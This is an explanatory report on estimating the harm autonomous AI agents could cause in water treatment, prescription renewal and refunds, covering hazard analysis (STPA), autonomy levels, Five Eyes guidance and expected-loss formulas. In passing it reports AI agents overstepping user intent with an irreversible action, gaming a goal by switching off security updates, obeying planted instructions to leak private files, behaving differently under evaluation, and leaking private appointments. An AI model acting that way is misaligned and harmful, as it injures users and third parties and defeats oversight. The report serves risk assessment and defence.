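# Assessing the harm an autonomous AI agent could cause before it runs in industrial plants, healthcare or finance

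## What must an assessment of an AI agent establish?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through tools, without a person directing each step. The model is usually a large language model, the kind that also runs chatbots. The tools are other programs it can call, such as a database search, a payment service or the controls of a pump. A person can decide whether to act on a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may have already sent a wrong payment before anyone can check it. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* that agents' errors last and have consequences because agents act on the world and do not merely describe it.

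Some organisations now give agents work where such errors could injure people or cost a great deal of money. They use agents in healthcare, in businesses that move money, and in operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. Before an agent starts work in these settings, someone has to estimate what it could damage, how badly and how often, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. Engineers, doctors and bankers have long made such estimates about machines, drugs and loans, but an agent is harder to assess because it chooses its own next step.

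Three invented agents illustrate the possible harms. A waterworks agent reads the sensors of a treatment plant and sets pump speeds and the chlorine dose. Its mistakes could make a town's water unsafe or cut off the supply. A medication agent takes patients' requests, checks their records and sends renewed prescriptions to a pharmacy. It can renew a drug that a doctor would have stopped, or fail to renew one that a patient needs. A refund agent reads customers' complaints and issues refunds through a company's payment service. Each of its errors is likely to be small, but it can make a great many in a day.

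### The terms of the estimate

Suppose the refund agent misreads a complaint about a $40 kettle and orders a payment of $4,000. That is a *harmful action*, one that would cause harm if nothing stopped it. If the payment service rejects everything above $200, the company loses nothing. The limit is a *barrier*, a safeguard outside the model that prevents a harmful action from causing harm or limits the harm. An instruction telling the agent never to pay more than $200 is not a barrier, because it works only as long as the model obeys it. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may run, Srivastava (2026) likewise counts a mechanism as a deployment control only if it is outside the model's own judgment.

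A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some foreseeable conditions, and it can exist before the agent has done anything. For example, it is a hazard if an agent has an inbox open to strangers and permission to make payments. Water leaving a treatment plant with too little chlorine is also a hazard, although people fall ill only if the water contains germs that the chlorine should have killed.

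*Severity* is how bad the harm is once it happens, in a stated unit such as injuries, hours of outage or dollars. *Exposure* is how many tasks, people, assets or dollars the agent can affect in a stated period. If a refund agent that handles 10,000 complaints a day makes the same mistakes at the same rate as one that handles 50, it will lose 200 times as much on average. *Blast radius* is how far the effect of one harmful action can spread before someone contains it.

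*Reversibility* is whether anyone can undo an action, how fast, and with how much effort or expense. Srivastava sorts actions into four classes: no effect outside the system, automatically reversible, reversible only with effort or compensation, and irreversible. A mistaken refund usually belongs in the third, since the company can write to the customer and ask for the money back. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had gone further than its user meant. The assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier or later than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer, who had not asked it for anything, from a waiting list and could not reverse that.

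*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the assessor has accounted for the barriers. Srivastava distinguishes it from inherent risk, which is what the agent could do without any barriers. A strong barrier lowers the residual risk but not the inherent risk, so a system that could kill someone is still treated strictly however good its safeguards look. Where the evidence for a barrier is thin, the assessor must record an upper bound or state that there is no estimate, and a missing estimate must not be treated as zero. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has validated R-BED empirically, so although it offers a careful vocabulary, there is no evidence yet that using it leads to better decisions.

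### The configured system, not the model

All these terms apply to a *configured system*, which means the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. Suppose two shops rent the same model. One caps the model's payment tool at $50 and has a clerk read every unusual case. The other sets no cap, and its staff press the approval button without looking. A test of the model alone would give both shops the same result, even though the second could lose far more money.

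The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reached a similar view by looking at capability. Its update on "harnesses", the software around a model that handles planning, tool use and the checking of results, cites cyber security benchmarks on which a well-built harness mattered as much as the model. It concluded that mid-tier models in a good harness can do about as well as the best models. The benchmarks tested finding vulnerabilities in software, not tasks such as dosing chlorine, but if a model's surroundings can change so much of what it is able to do, they can presumably also change what it is able to damage. An estimate of harm therefore applies only to the configuration assessed, because adding a tool or raising a limit creates a different system.

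### Degrees of autonomy

How much the agent may do without a person changes the estimate of harm more visibly than any other setting. Engineers have long graded automation, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. It mentions the SAE J3016 levels for self-driving cars as a later scale in the same spirit. There are several competing scales for AI agents. Su and colleagues grade agents largely by what they can do, from tools without memory up to systems with lasting goals. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade them by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very able agent has little autonomy if it must consult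 its user before each action. This view is more useful for estimating harm because whoever deploys the agent can choose how much autonomy it has.

The harm an agent could cause depends on what a person does between the agent's choice and its effect. An agent at a water works, for example, might only read the chlorine dose, recommend a change to it, make the change after an operator approves, make it unless an operator stops it, or make it with no operator involved.

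If the agent can only read data, it monitors the sensors and writes a summary for the shift. It cannot change the dose, but it can leave an alarm out of the summary or leak plant data, so the assessor needs to estimate the harm from each. If the agent recommends a dose and the operator enters it by hand, a wrong dose reaches the water only if the operator accepts it, so the assessor needs to know how often operators do. They may do so more often than one would hope, because *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, lists over-reliance as a risk even at the first level of autonomy.

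When the agent acts after approval, the operator clicks and the agent changes the dose itself. This is more convenient than carrying out a recommendation by hand, but it gives the agent write access to the control system. A software fault or an intruder could then cause a dose change without any click, unless something outside the agent enforces the approval. An agent that acts unless stopped announces a change and carries it out after a delay of, say, ten minutes. The estimate of harm then depends on whether anyone is watching, even at three in the morning, and whether ten minutes is long enough to see that the dose is wrong. When the agent acts alone, nobody reviews the change before it happens. The harm is then limited by the equipment, such as a controller that refuses any dose outside a fixed band, and by how quickly someone notices. Exposure also grows, because an agent that doesn't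 wait for a person can change the dose every minute instead of a few times a shift.

One agent may have several degrees of autonomy at once. At the fourth of Feng and colleagues' levels, the agent asks for approval only in risky situations that someone has specified, and handles the rest by itself. The assessor therefore has to grade each kind of action. An agent might, for example, adjust pump speeds by itself but adjust chlorine only after approval. A highly autonomous agent may also be able to do almost no harm. Feng and colleagues describe one that runs in the background all day without supervision but can only call a calculator.

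### Five questions, and some neighbouring ones

An assessment must first establish what could go wrong, including harm that doesn't come from a malfunction. Srivastava distinguishes harm from a failure, harm from misuse, and harm from a system that did exactly what its designers intended. The assessment must also establish how severe the harm could be, in both the usual case and the worst plausible case, and how often it could occur, which depends on the agent's rate of harmful actions and its exposure. It must then identify what would stop the harm, counting a barrier only if there is evidence that it works. Finally, it must name who accepts the remaining risk, whatever legal duties also apply. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to settle before deployment who owns the agent,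 who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it.

The more familiar model benchmarks, security audits and privacy assessments each answer only part of this. For example, a hospital might stop a patient's drug on Friday, but the change doesn't reach the medication agent's database until Tuesday. On Monday the agent renews the drug, and the patient takes it. A model benchmark, which scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, would mark the renewal correct because it fits the record. A security audit, which looks for ways an attacker could get in or gain rights, would miss the error because there was no attacker. A privacy assessment, which checks who obtains personal data and on what grounds, would miss it because everyone was entitled to the data they saw. An assessment of harm needs all three as evidence, particularly the security audit, because an intruder can make harmful actions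 more frequent. It does not replace them, and Srivastava's method requires the record of a high-consequence system to cite separate security and privacy assessments wherever those concerns arise.

Benchmarks have a further weakness, because a model's behaviour in chat carries over poorly to its behaviour with tools. Researchers at the software company Intuit tested thirteen open-source models in ten simulated agent jobs, including coding assistance, printer management and operating a delivery drone. Each job had its own rules, and the researchers used attacks to try to make the agent break them. Help Net Security's *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways* (2025) reports that the best models scored about 0.88 to 0.89 and a few of the smallest fell below 0.40, though size did not predict the score. Models that resisted general jailbreak prompts better were, if anything, slightly worse at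 keeping the rules as agents. Scores on a chat test of policy-following matched the agent results only moderately. Thirteen models are too few to settle how strong these relations are, and the jobs were simulated, but the results are enough to show that a chat score is a poor substitute for testing the agent.

### The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026

The most authoritative general advice on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published it jointly on 1 May 2026. According to a legal summary, Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, it is the alliance's first guidance specifically on such systems and contains over 100 recommendations.

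The agencies sort the risks into five groups. *Privilege* risks come from giving an agent more access than its task needs. In their example, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent, inherits the agent's broad rights, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took these actions. *Design and configuration* risks include checking permissions only at start-up. *Behaviour* risks cover agents that reach a goal in a way nobody wanted, as when an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates to avoid restarts. They also cover deception and manipulation by outsiders. *Structural* risks arise from the connections between agents and tools, as when one agent invents a result and the next accepts it as true, so the error spreads. *Accountability* risks arise when several agents share a job, such as approving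 payments, and nobody can tell which one caused a mistake.

These groups help identify what could go wrong, and the accountability group also bears on who answers for it. The agencies give no frequencies or amounts of loss for them. Complex models can behave in ways that their creators did not foresee, which, the agencies write, "makes it difficult to assess security risks fully before deployment." They explain that the same prompt can lead to different actions on different occasions, that agents can chain tools in unexpected orders, and that some models behave differently under evaluation. They recommend system-theoretic analysis, which examines interactions across the whole system. They also tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment before efficiency.

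Some of the five questions are harder to answer than others. How often an agent will act harmfully depends on the model's behaviour, which is hard to predict, but how much money it can pay out or how far it can change a chlorine dose depends on permissions and equipment that people can inspect. An assessor who trusts the frequency estimate least should therefore rely on limits to severity and exposure, and on barriers that work even when the model behaves unexpectedly.

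The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is better understood as a starting point than a ban on other uses, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to go beyond it. The same document prescribes human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be pointless under a ban, and recommends expanding access and autonomy in phases. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again advised beginning with lower-risk uses before expanding. All three example agents go beyond that starting point once they act alone, because drinking water and access to a payment system are hardly low-risk, and health records are sensitive even for an agent that only reads them. How much proof is needed remains open, because the agencies want organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility but give no threshold for "low-risk".

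Organizations are already deploying agents without waiting for such an assessment. The agencies write that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure, but they don't name an installation, and they refer plant operators to separate guidance from December 2025 on AI in operational technology (OT). A plant that followed the advice would start with agents that only read data and make recommendations, and would not let them change its setpoints.

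In healthcare, a system from the company Doctronic closely resembles the medication agent. Utah allows it to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state is increasing the system's autonomy in steps. Under the plan Healthesystems describes, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and physicians review the decisions for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. An undated update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* placed the pilot in the first phase, so the agent was still acting after approval. By October, Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) listed pilots by three more companies and two health systems that had signed on. The gradual approach fits the agencies' advice, but the task does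 not, because it involves patient records and could cause injury.

For finance, the agencies describe two scenarios but no real cases. One is the procurement agent, and the other is a customer-support system through which an intruder reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. A firm following their advice could let a refund agent draft payments for a person to release. It would need a reasoned estimate of loss before letting the agent pay anyone by itself.

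## How are the ways an agent could do harm found?

If a hazard is missing from the assessor's list, nobody estimates its probability or severity or plans a barrier against it, and the final estimate of harm comes out too low. Engineers have several methods for drawing up this list. For an AI agent, they start with what the agent is able to do.

### The action inventory

An *action inventory* lists every tool call the agent can make. For each call the assessor records its scope (the people, records, machines or accounts it can reach), its limit (the most it can do at once or in a day) and its reversibility. An inventory for the medication agent, with invented details, might look like this:

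| Tool call | Scope | Limit | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a health record | Every patient of the clinic | None | Nobody can take back a leak |
| Send a renewal to the pharmacy | Drugs on an approved list | 90 days' supply | The clinic can cancel until the patient collects the drug |
| Close a request | Any open request | None | Staff can reopen it if they notice |
| Refer a request to a physician | Any open request | None, though physicians have time for about 40 a day | Easy to withdraw |
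| Send a message to a patient | Any patient with an open request | None on the content | A correction may arrive too late |

The assessor should take these entries from the agent's actual permissions, not its job description. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

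The last row is included because an agent without a prescribing tool can still harm patients through the messages it sends. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for health agents that talk to patients, describes agents that told patients to pause metformin, a diabetes drug, or to stop taking methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, without advising them to check with a clinician. The problem was worst in one of the weaker models.

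Harm can also come from a combination of tool calls that each look harmless. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) cites a case on the code-sharing site GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. An inventory would list reading and publishing separately, so the assessor needs a way to work out when the agent's actions become dangerous together.

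### STPA on the medication agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one method for finding the ways an agent could do harm. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is the standard guide. Engineers apply STPA to aircraft, cars and railways, and the Five Eyes agencies recommend it and its security extension, STPA-Sec, for AI agents.

The analyst describes the system as a set of controllers, which may be people, teams or programs. Each controller gives commands, called *control actions*, to whatever it controls and gets feedback about the result. It also has a *process model*, its picture of the current state of what it controls. Accidents often happen when the process model is wrong, according to *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, an undated set of slides.

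*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates this with a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded during the descent. The vibration produced a false touchdown signal, and the computer shut off the engines. The craft was still 40 metres up, according to a 2018 slide deck from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering. The software requirements had not mentioned the false signals, so the program behaved as specified. An AI agent's process model consists largely of the text the agent is working from, such as a health record, and that text can be just as wrong.

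STPA has four steps. The analyst begins by identifying the *losses*, which are outcomes that the people concerned would not accept, and the hazards that could lead to them. Doshi and colleagues find losses by listing everyone the system affects, asking what each of them values, and counting harm to any of those things as a loss. Patients value their health and privacy, so the losses for the medication agent include injury and the exposure of private information. The hazards include a patient receiving a drug that is unsafe for them, a patient running out of a drug they need, and a stranger seeing a health record. The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint on the whole system, such as that no patient may run out of a drug they need.

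Next the analyst draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. At the clinic, the medical director decides which drugs the agent may renew. The agent sends renewals to the pharmacy, the pharmacist hands over the drug, and the patient takes it or doesn't. The agent gets feedback through the health record, test results and the patient's messages. The diagram can reveal gaps, and here it shows that the agent gets no feedback on whether the patient collected the drug.

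In the third step, the analyst looks for circumstances in which each control action would lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities: the controller fails to give the command, gives it when it is unsafe or in an unsafe form, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, points out that the analyst does not yet ask why this would happen or whether a safeguard would prevent it. The result is a list of *unsafe control actions*, which resemble the harmful actions defined earlier but include failures to act.

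| What goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| No command | The agent leaves a request for an epilepsy drug open until the patient runs out | A timer outside the agent passes open requests to a pharmacist three days before the supply ends |
| Unsafe command | The agent renews a drug that a hospital has stopped | The prescribing service rejects any drug that is not on the patient's current list |
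| Unsafe command | The agent tells a patient to stop taking methotrexate | The messaging service sends only templates that a clinician has approved |
| Wrong time or order | The agent renews a drug before the result of a required blood test arrives | The prescribing service rejects such drugs unless the record contains a recent result |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps renewing a drug after a physician should have reviewed it | The prescribing service rejects renewals after the review date |

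Every constraint in the table specifies an enforcer outside the agent, but the constraints can still conflict. Three of them make the prescribing service reject renewals, which could leave a patient without a drug, the hazard in the top row. The timer helps only if the pharmacist has time to handle the requests it passes on. The analyst therefore has to go through the table again after adding the constraints.

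The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur or a correct command could fail to take effect. In the earlier example, the agent's database was late to record that the drug had been stopped. If the prescribing service checks the same database, it will approve the renewal too. The scenario shows that the constraint in the table is too weak. The service would have to check with the hospital directly, and refer the patient to a physician if it got no answer.

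Other scenarios lead to the same renewal. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists causes of harm from clinical agents, including incomplete records, mishandled contraindications (reasons why a patient should not take a drug) and putting throughput before patient safety. A medication agent might put throughput first if its instructions treat having no open requests as success, because renewing a drug is usually the quickest way to close a request. Analysts new to STPA may get stuck when building scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios that also lets reviewers look for gaps.

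The finished analysis contains no probabilities, only the events that need them.

### How FMEA and HAZOP differ

Many plants and hospitals already use older methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst lists each component, the ways it can fail, and the effects of each failure. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team divides a process into sections, states what each is designed to do, and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to quantities such as flow or pressure.

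Suppose a manager tells the waterworks agent to cut the cost of chemicals, and it lowers the chlorine dose too far. The pump, valve and sensors all work, so an FMEA has no broken part to start from. The analyst could enter "chooses the wrong dose" as a failure of the agent, but that entry would cover almost everything the analyst needs to examine, and the method offers little help in breaking it down. HAZOP does better, because the team would apply the guide word "less" to the flow of chlorine and find the hazard. When they looked for causes, they would probably think of a blocked pipe or an empty tank, but whether anyone suggested a misread goal would depend on who was on the team.

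An agent that misreads its data causes similar trouble. In the case of the stopped drug, the database updated on schedule and the agent followed the record. An FMEA would catch the error only if someone counted a routine delay as a failure, and a HAZOP only if the team treated information as one of the flows in the process.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues decided against using hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) or failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to study coding agents inside AI companies. They argue that HAZOP assumes well-defined stages with a clear purpose and no adversary, and that FMEA is less suited to risks that arise from interactions. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) makes a similar case for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in a medical setting. *STAMP/STPA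 Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) applies STPA to AI because a system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard.

This is a good argument, but it isn't based on a direct comparison of the methods. Carlucci and colleagues rejected the older methods on methodological grounds and did not try them on the same agent. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found the causes it identified. Equipment such as pumps can also still fail, so a plant that already has a HAZOP should keep it and add an STPA for the agent.

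### What analyses of AI agents have found

Mylius applied all four steps of STPA to an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might send the company's code to outsiders. Mylius worked from a published sketch of the safeguards and traced four unsafe control actions to loss scenarios. Some of the causes had little to do with the AI model. Staff might delay a shutdown under commercial pressure because the security team lacked the authority to insist, or a reset of the agent's memory might fail unnoticed because nothing checked it. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding causes it left out is only weak evidence for STPA. Nobody has yet shown that the same work on a real agent would prevent harm, and Mylius recommends a pilot study at an AI company.

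Some evidence suggests that the effort is manageable. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects. Finding these at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But those incidents concerned the reliability of Google's services, not AI agents.

Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a typical AI company from public documents. The documents named someone who could expand an agent's deployment before an audit, but nobody with a matching power to reduce it. They also questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay could keep up with an agent that acts much faster. The companies may well have better arrangements that they haven't made public. The same checks would be useful at a waterworks, where an alarm that takes half an hour to reach an operator does little to stop an agent that changes the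 chemical dose every minute.

Doshi and colleagues turned hazards into rules that software could enforce. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts, using tools that list events, change them and send emails. In one case, the user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The agent moves a work meeting to make room for it and discloses the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues.

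The team used STPA to derive two requirements. Emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell all invitees about a change. The team translated these into rules about tool calls. The system blocks some sequences of calls and flows of data, requires others, allows others without asking, and makes the user confirm doubtful ones. Applying these rules requires information about what each tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. Doshi and colleagues propose labelling every tool with this information, which would also fill in part of the action inventory.

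The rules were tested on a small formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searches all possible sequences of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent in the model could still reschedule an event and notify people. The test did not involve a real agent. The software to intercept actual tool calls was still only planned, and it could protect private data only if the labels were correct.

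### When several agents work together

When an organisation divides a job among several agents, each agent's messages become commands or feedback for the others. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways such a group can fail even when one organisation controls every agent, and illustrates them with invented cases.

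In a *cascading reliability failure*, agents accept an error and build on it. For example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and the purchasing, production and transport agents commit millions before a manager notices. *Communication failures* happen when agents understand a message differently. For example, a power grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean the fault is fixed and tells residents to use power normally, which causes another blackout.

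*Monoculture collapse* occurs when agents share a weakness because they use the same or similar models. For example, five fraud-detection agents might all miss the same trick, and their agreement would look like confirmation. With *conformity bias*, agents influence each other, as when a panel of marketing agents adopts the view of whichever one spoke first and most confidently. A *deficient theory of mind* means an agent doesn't consider what the others know or are about to do. For example, one agent might order stock for an expected rush while another raises the price so far that the rush never comes. *Mixed motives* arise when agents have separate targets and pursue them at the organisation's expense.

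These patterns matter when someone proposes a second agent as a safeguard. Suppose the clinic adds one to check the medication agent's renewals. If both agents use the same model and the same late record, both will miss that the hospital stopped the drug. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, where one fault defeats several barriers or agents at once. In an STPA, the analyst would treat the second agent as another controller, and the diagram would show that both agents depend on the same feedback.

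Reid and colleagues offer the six as a starting point, not a complete catalogue. They leave out severity, remedies and agents that outsiders control, and they focus more on agents that fail through incompetence than on agents that deceive. Their cases illustrate how a failure could unfold but aren't evidence of how often failures happen.

### Can the list ever be complete?

Any list of a general-purpose agent's hazards is unlikely to be complete, because nobody can foresee everything the agent might do. Doshi and colleagues accept much of this argument and restrict their method to agents with a specific task, because the scope of a general-purpose agent makes it hard to state precise safety requirements.

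An analyst can constrain an action without predicting everything that might cause it. If a payment service rejects every refund above $200, it blocks a larger one whether the agent misread the complaint, obeyed a fraudster or failed in a way nobody has imagined. The analyst does have to cover all the actions, but there may not be many. The medication agent's inventory has five tool calls, and if each can be unsafe in four ways, there are 20 combinations to consider.

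I think this reply is right about causes, but it leaves two other gaps.

The first is that some tools are open-ended. A web browser, a command line or a free-text message is one row in the inventory but allows endless actions. The templates in the medication agent's table avoid this problem, but only by preventing free conversation with patients.

The other gap is that the constraints can miss circumstances that make an action unsafe. A $200 limit works the same way whatever the facts are, but whether a prescription renewal is safe depends on the patient. If a drug has become dangerous because the patient is pregnant, all the checks in the table would still approve it, since nobody wrote a constraint about pregnancy. Analysts will also differ over which circumstances to include. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to identify different hazards from the same sources, and consider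 this normal for such methods, which still rely on judgement but allow others to inspect it.

The objection is therefore stronger against agents with broad tools than against agents with a few narrow ones. An organisation can remove tools until the list of possible harms is short enough to finish. If the agent needs a command line or a browser, the assessor should assume that it could do anything its permissions allow. Doshi and colleagues accept that in some safety-critical settings it may be right to give an agent very little autonomy, or not to use one.

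### Letting a language model draft the analysis

A large control structure can produce hundreds of combinations, which are tedious to work through, so several research groups have used language models to draft hazard analyses. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) describes a tool in which ordinary software creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and way of being unsafe. The language model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip any, but what it writes can still be poor.

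The team had five models analyse a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The model with the shortest lists identified an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and the one with the longest identified 183. No safety engineers had analysed the same systems for comparison, so it is impossible to tell how many dangers the short lists missed or how much of the long ones was padding.

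Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself. They found that it could cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, write a constraint too vague to test, or leave no record of which model wrote what. They used such hazards to derive eight rules for running the tool, which supplement 21 rules for what it writes. On 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the 21 writing rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. But the team wrote the scoring scheme themselves, and outside experts have not checked it.

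A first run suggested that the tool identified more of its own hazards when it had the full set of rules, but this result did not hold up. When the run was repeated with fixed settings, its output mentioned six of the eight governance topics with no rules and only three with the full set. This is a good reason not to trust a single run of such a tool.

A model can save time by writing a first draft of the analysis, if a clinician or plant engineer then checks the draft and looks for omissions. It would be better to use a different model from the one inside the agent, because a model that fails to detect a danger when it acts may also fail to detect it when it drafts the analysis.

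## How is expected harm calculated?

A list of hazards doesn't include probabilities, so it can't show whether an agent will probably cost $100 a year or $1 million. The usual next step is to estimate *expected harm*, the average harm over a stated period. In *CENTRY*, a proposed system for monitoring AI risk, Banerjee and Raju (2026) define it as the sum of the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. For example, an agent with a 1% chance of losing $5,000 in a month, and no other possible losses, has an expected loss of $50 a month.

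Nobody can list every possible outcome, so several recent papers split expected harm into a few factors that an assessor can estimate one at a time.

### Three factors

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split expected loss into the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of that harm. Srivastava restated the split in R-BED, in November 2026, in a form that needs fewer assumptions:

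expected loss per task = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × mean severity given harm

P stands for probability. A failure is one specified kind of harmful action, such as ordering too large a refund, and P(harm given failure) is the share of those actions that cause harm despite the barriers. All three factors apply to one system in one specific configuration.

The equation follows from the definition of an average. A task causes a loss of this kind only if the agent fails and the failure then causes harm; otherwise the loss is zero. The average loss per task is therefore the share of tasks that end in harm multiplied by the mean loss in those tasks. The share of tasks that end in harm is the share in which the agent fails multiplied by the share of failures that get past the barriers.

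Srivastava works through an invented example. In 1,000 sessions an agent fails 40 times, 32 of the failures cause harm, and the mean severity is 60 units of currency. The total loss is 1,920, so the expected loss is 1.92 per session. The operator then adds a limit that a server enforces outside the model. The agent still fails 40 times, but only one failure in 100 causes harm. The mean severity rises to 70, because the few harms that get past the limit are the larger ones, but the expected loss still falls to 0.028 per session. Anyone who changes one factor therefore has to check the others again.

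Srivastava and Sah had assumed that harm always begins with a failure, and that the failure rate does not depend on how much the system is allowed to do by itself. The second assumption is doubtful for agents because, as they point out, a highly automated system may handle more cases and so encounter more unusual ones. Srivastava instead uses the failure rate of the system as configured, and separately calculates harm that occurs without a failure.

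Like R-BED, which is the work of one independent researcher, Srivastava and Sah's version has no empirical support yet. The equation is true by definition, so it adds no knowledge, and its result is only as accurate as the three numbers someone puts in.

An example from Srivastava and Sah shows how easy it is to get those numbers wrong. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed software with a configuration error and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah treat this loss as the expected loss, assume that the firm could have lost at most $500 million, and use 0.9 as the probability that a failure leads to harm. From these numbers they deduce that each deployment had a 98% chance of failing. But an expected loss is an average over possible outcomes, and a single loss doesn't show how likely failure was. The 0.9 is also just the score they gave the firm's level of automation,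 not a measured probability.

### The evidence for each factor

To estimate P(failure), an assessor needs tests or records of the configured system on the mix of tasks it will handle. A failure rate measured on honest, clearly written complaints may be far too low for an agent that also receives fraudulent ones. Rare failures are hard to measure.

P(harm given failure) needs a different kind of test, in which testers cause the failure on purpose and see whether the barriers stop it. For instance, they might send oversized payment orders to a test copy of the payment service. Waiting for the agent to fail by itself might take months and produce only a handful of cases. Srivastava and Sah propose measuring how often a wrong output takes effect. That rate equals P(harm given failure) only if every wrong output that takes effect does harm. If some patients notice a wrong prescription renewal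 and don't take the drug, the estimate is too high, which is safer than too low.

Estimates of severity need evidence about consequences, such as past losses and the cost of correcting them. Srivastava warns against using the total value at stake. A company that pays out $30 million in refunds a year would not lose the full $30 million each time its agent made a mistake. Losses should be compared with what would have happened without the agent. If clerks would have lost $15,000 a year on the same claims and the agent loses $20,000, the agent adds $5,000 in annual losses. An agent can also reduce losses, but a company that claims this needs a fair comparison to support it.

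### A version from credit risk

Banks have long calculated the expected loss on a loan as the probability that the borrower defaults, times the share of the debt the bank will not recover, times the amount owed at default. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt this formula to a single AI agent, defining expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its blast radius. They work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own name. Their paper, dated August 2026, is preliminary, and they stress that all its numerical parameters are illustrative.

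Their first factor starts from a *hazard* per step, h. Here the word means the probability that any one step is a harmful action, not a dangerous state of the system. If the agent takes T steps in a task, and each carries the same hazard whatever happened before, the chance that no step is harmful is (1−h) multiplied by itself T times. The chance of at least one harmful action is the remainder:

P(harmful action) = 1 − (1−h)^T

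Risk therefore grows with the number of steps an agent takes before anyone reviews its work, but less than proportionally. If h is 1 in 10,000, doubling the steps from 50 to 100 raises the probability from 0.499% to 0.995%. Nagaraj and Lee write that risk grows more than proportionally when h is small, but that does not follow from the formula. Risk could grow that fast if one mistake made the next more likely, but then h would no longer be the same at every step.

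In this version, severity is the size of the harm times the share that can't be recovered. The recoverable share is the probability of detecting the harm in time, multiplied by the probability of repairing it once detected. If a company notices 80% of wrong $4,000 refunds in time and gets the money back in half of those cases, it recovers 40% on average, so the severity is $2,400 per refund. For an irreversible action, the recoverable share is zero. Blast radius is measured in accounts, records or dollars, including those behind permissions that the agent normally never uses but an attacker could activate.

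The two versions divide the same harm into different factors. In R-BED, severity includes how far the harm spreads, and barriers mostly lower P(harm given failure). Nagaraj and Lee's version has a separate factor for spread, and detection lowers the severity. Either version works, but an assessor who mixes them can easily count the same alarm twice, first for preventing the harm and then for reducing it.

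*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses expected harm as the probability of failure multiplied by exposure, the agent's authority to act, and the number of further steps before someone catches the failure. The book presents this formula as conceptual, to make the point that an organisation can reduce expected harm by narrowing what an agent may do, even if the model fails as often as before.

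### The refund agent's expected loss

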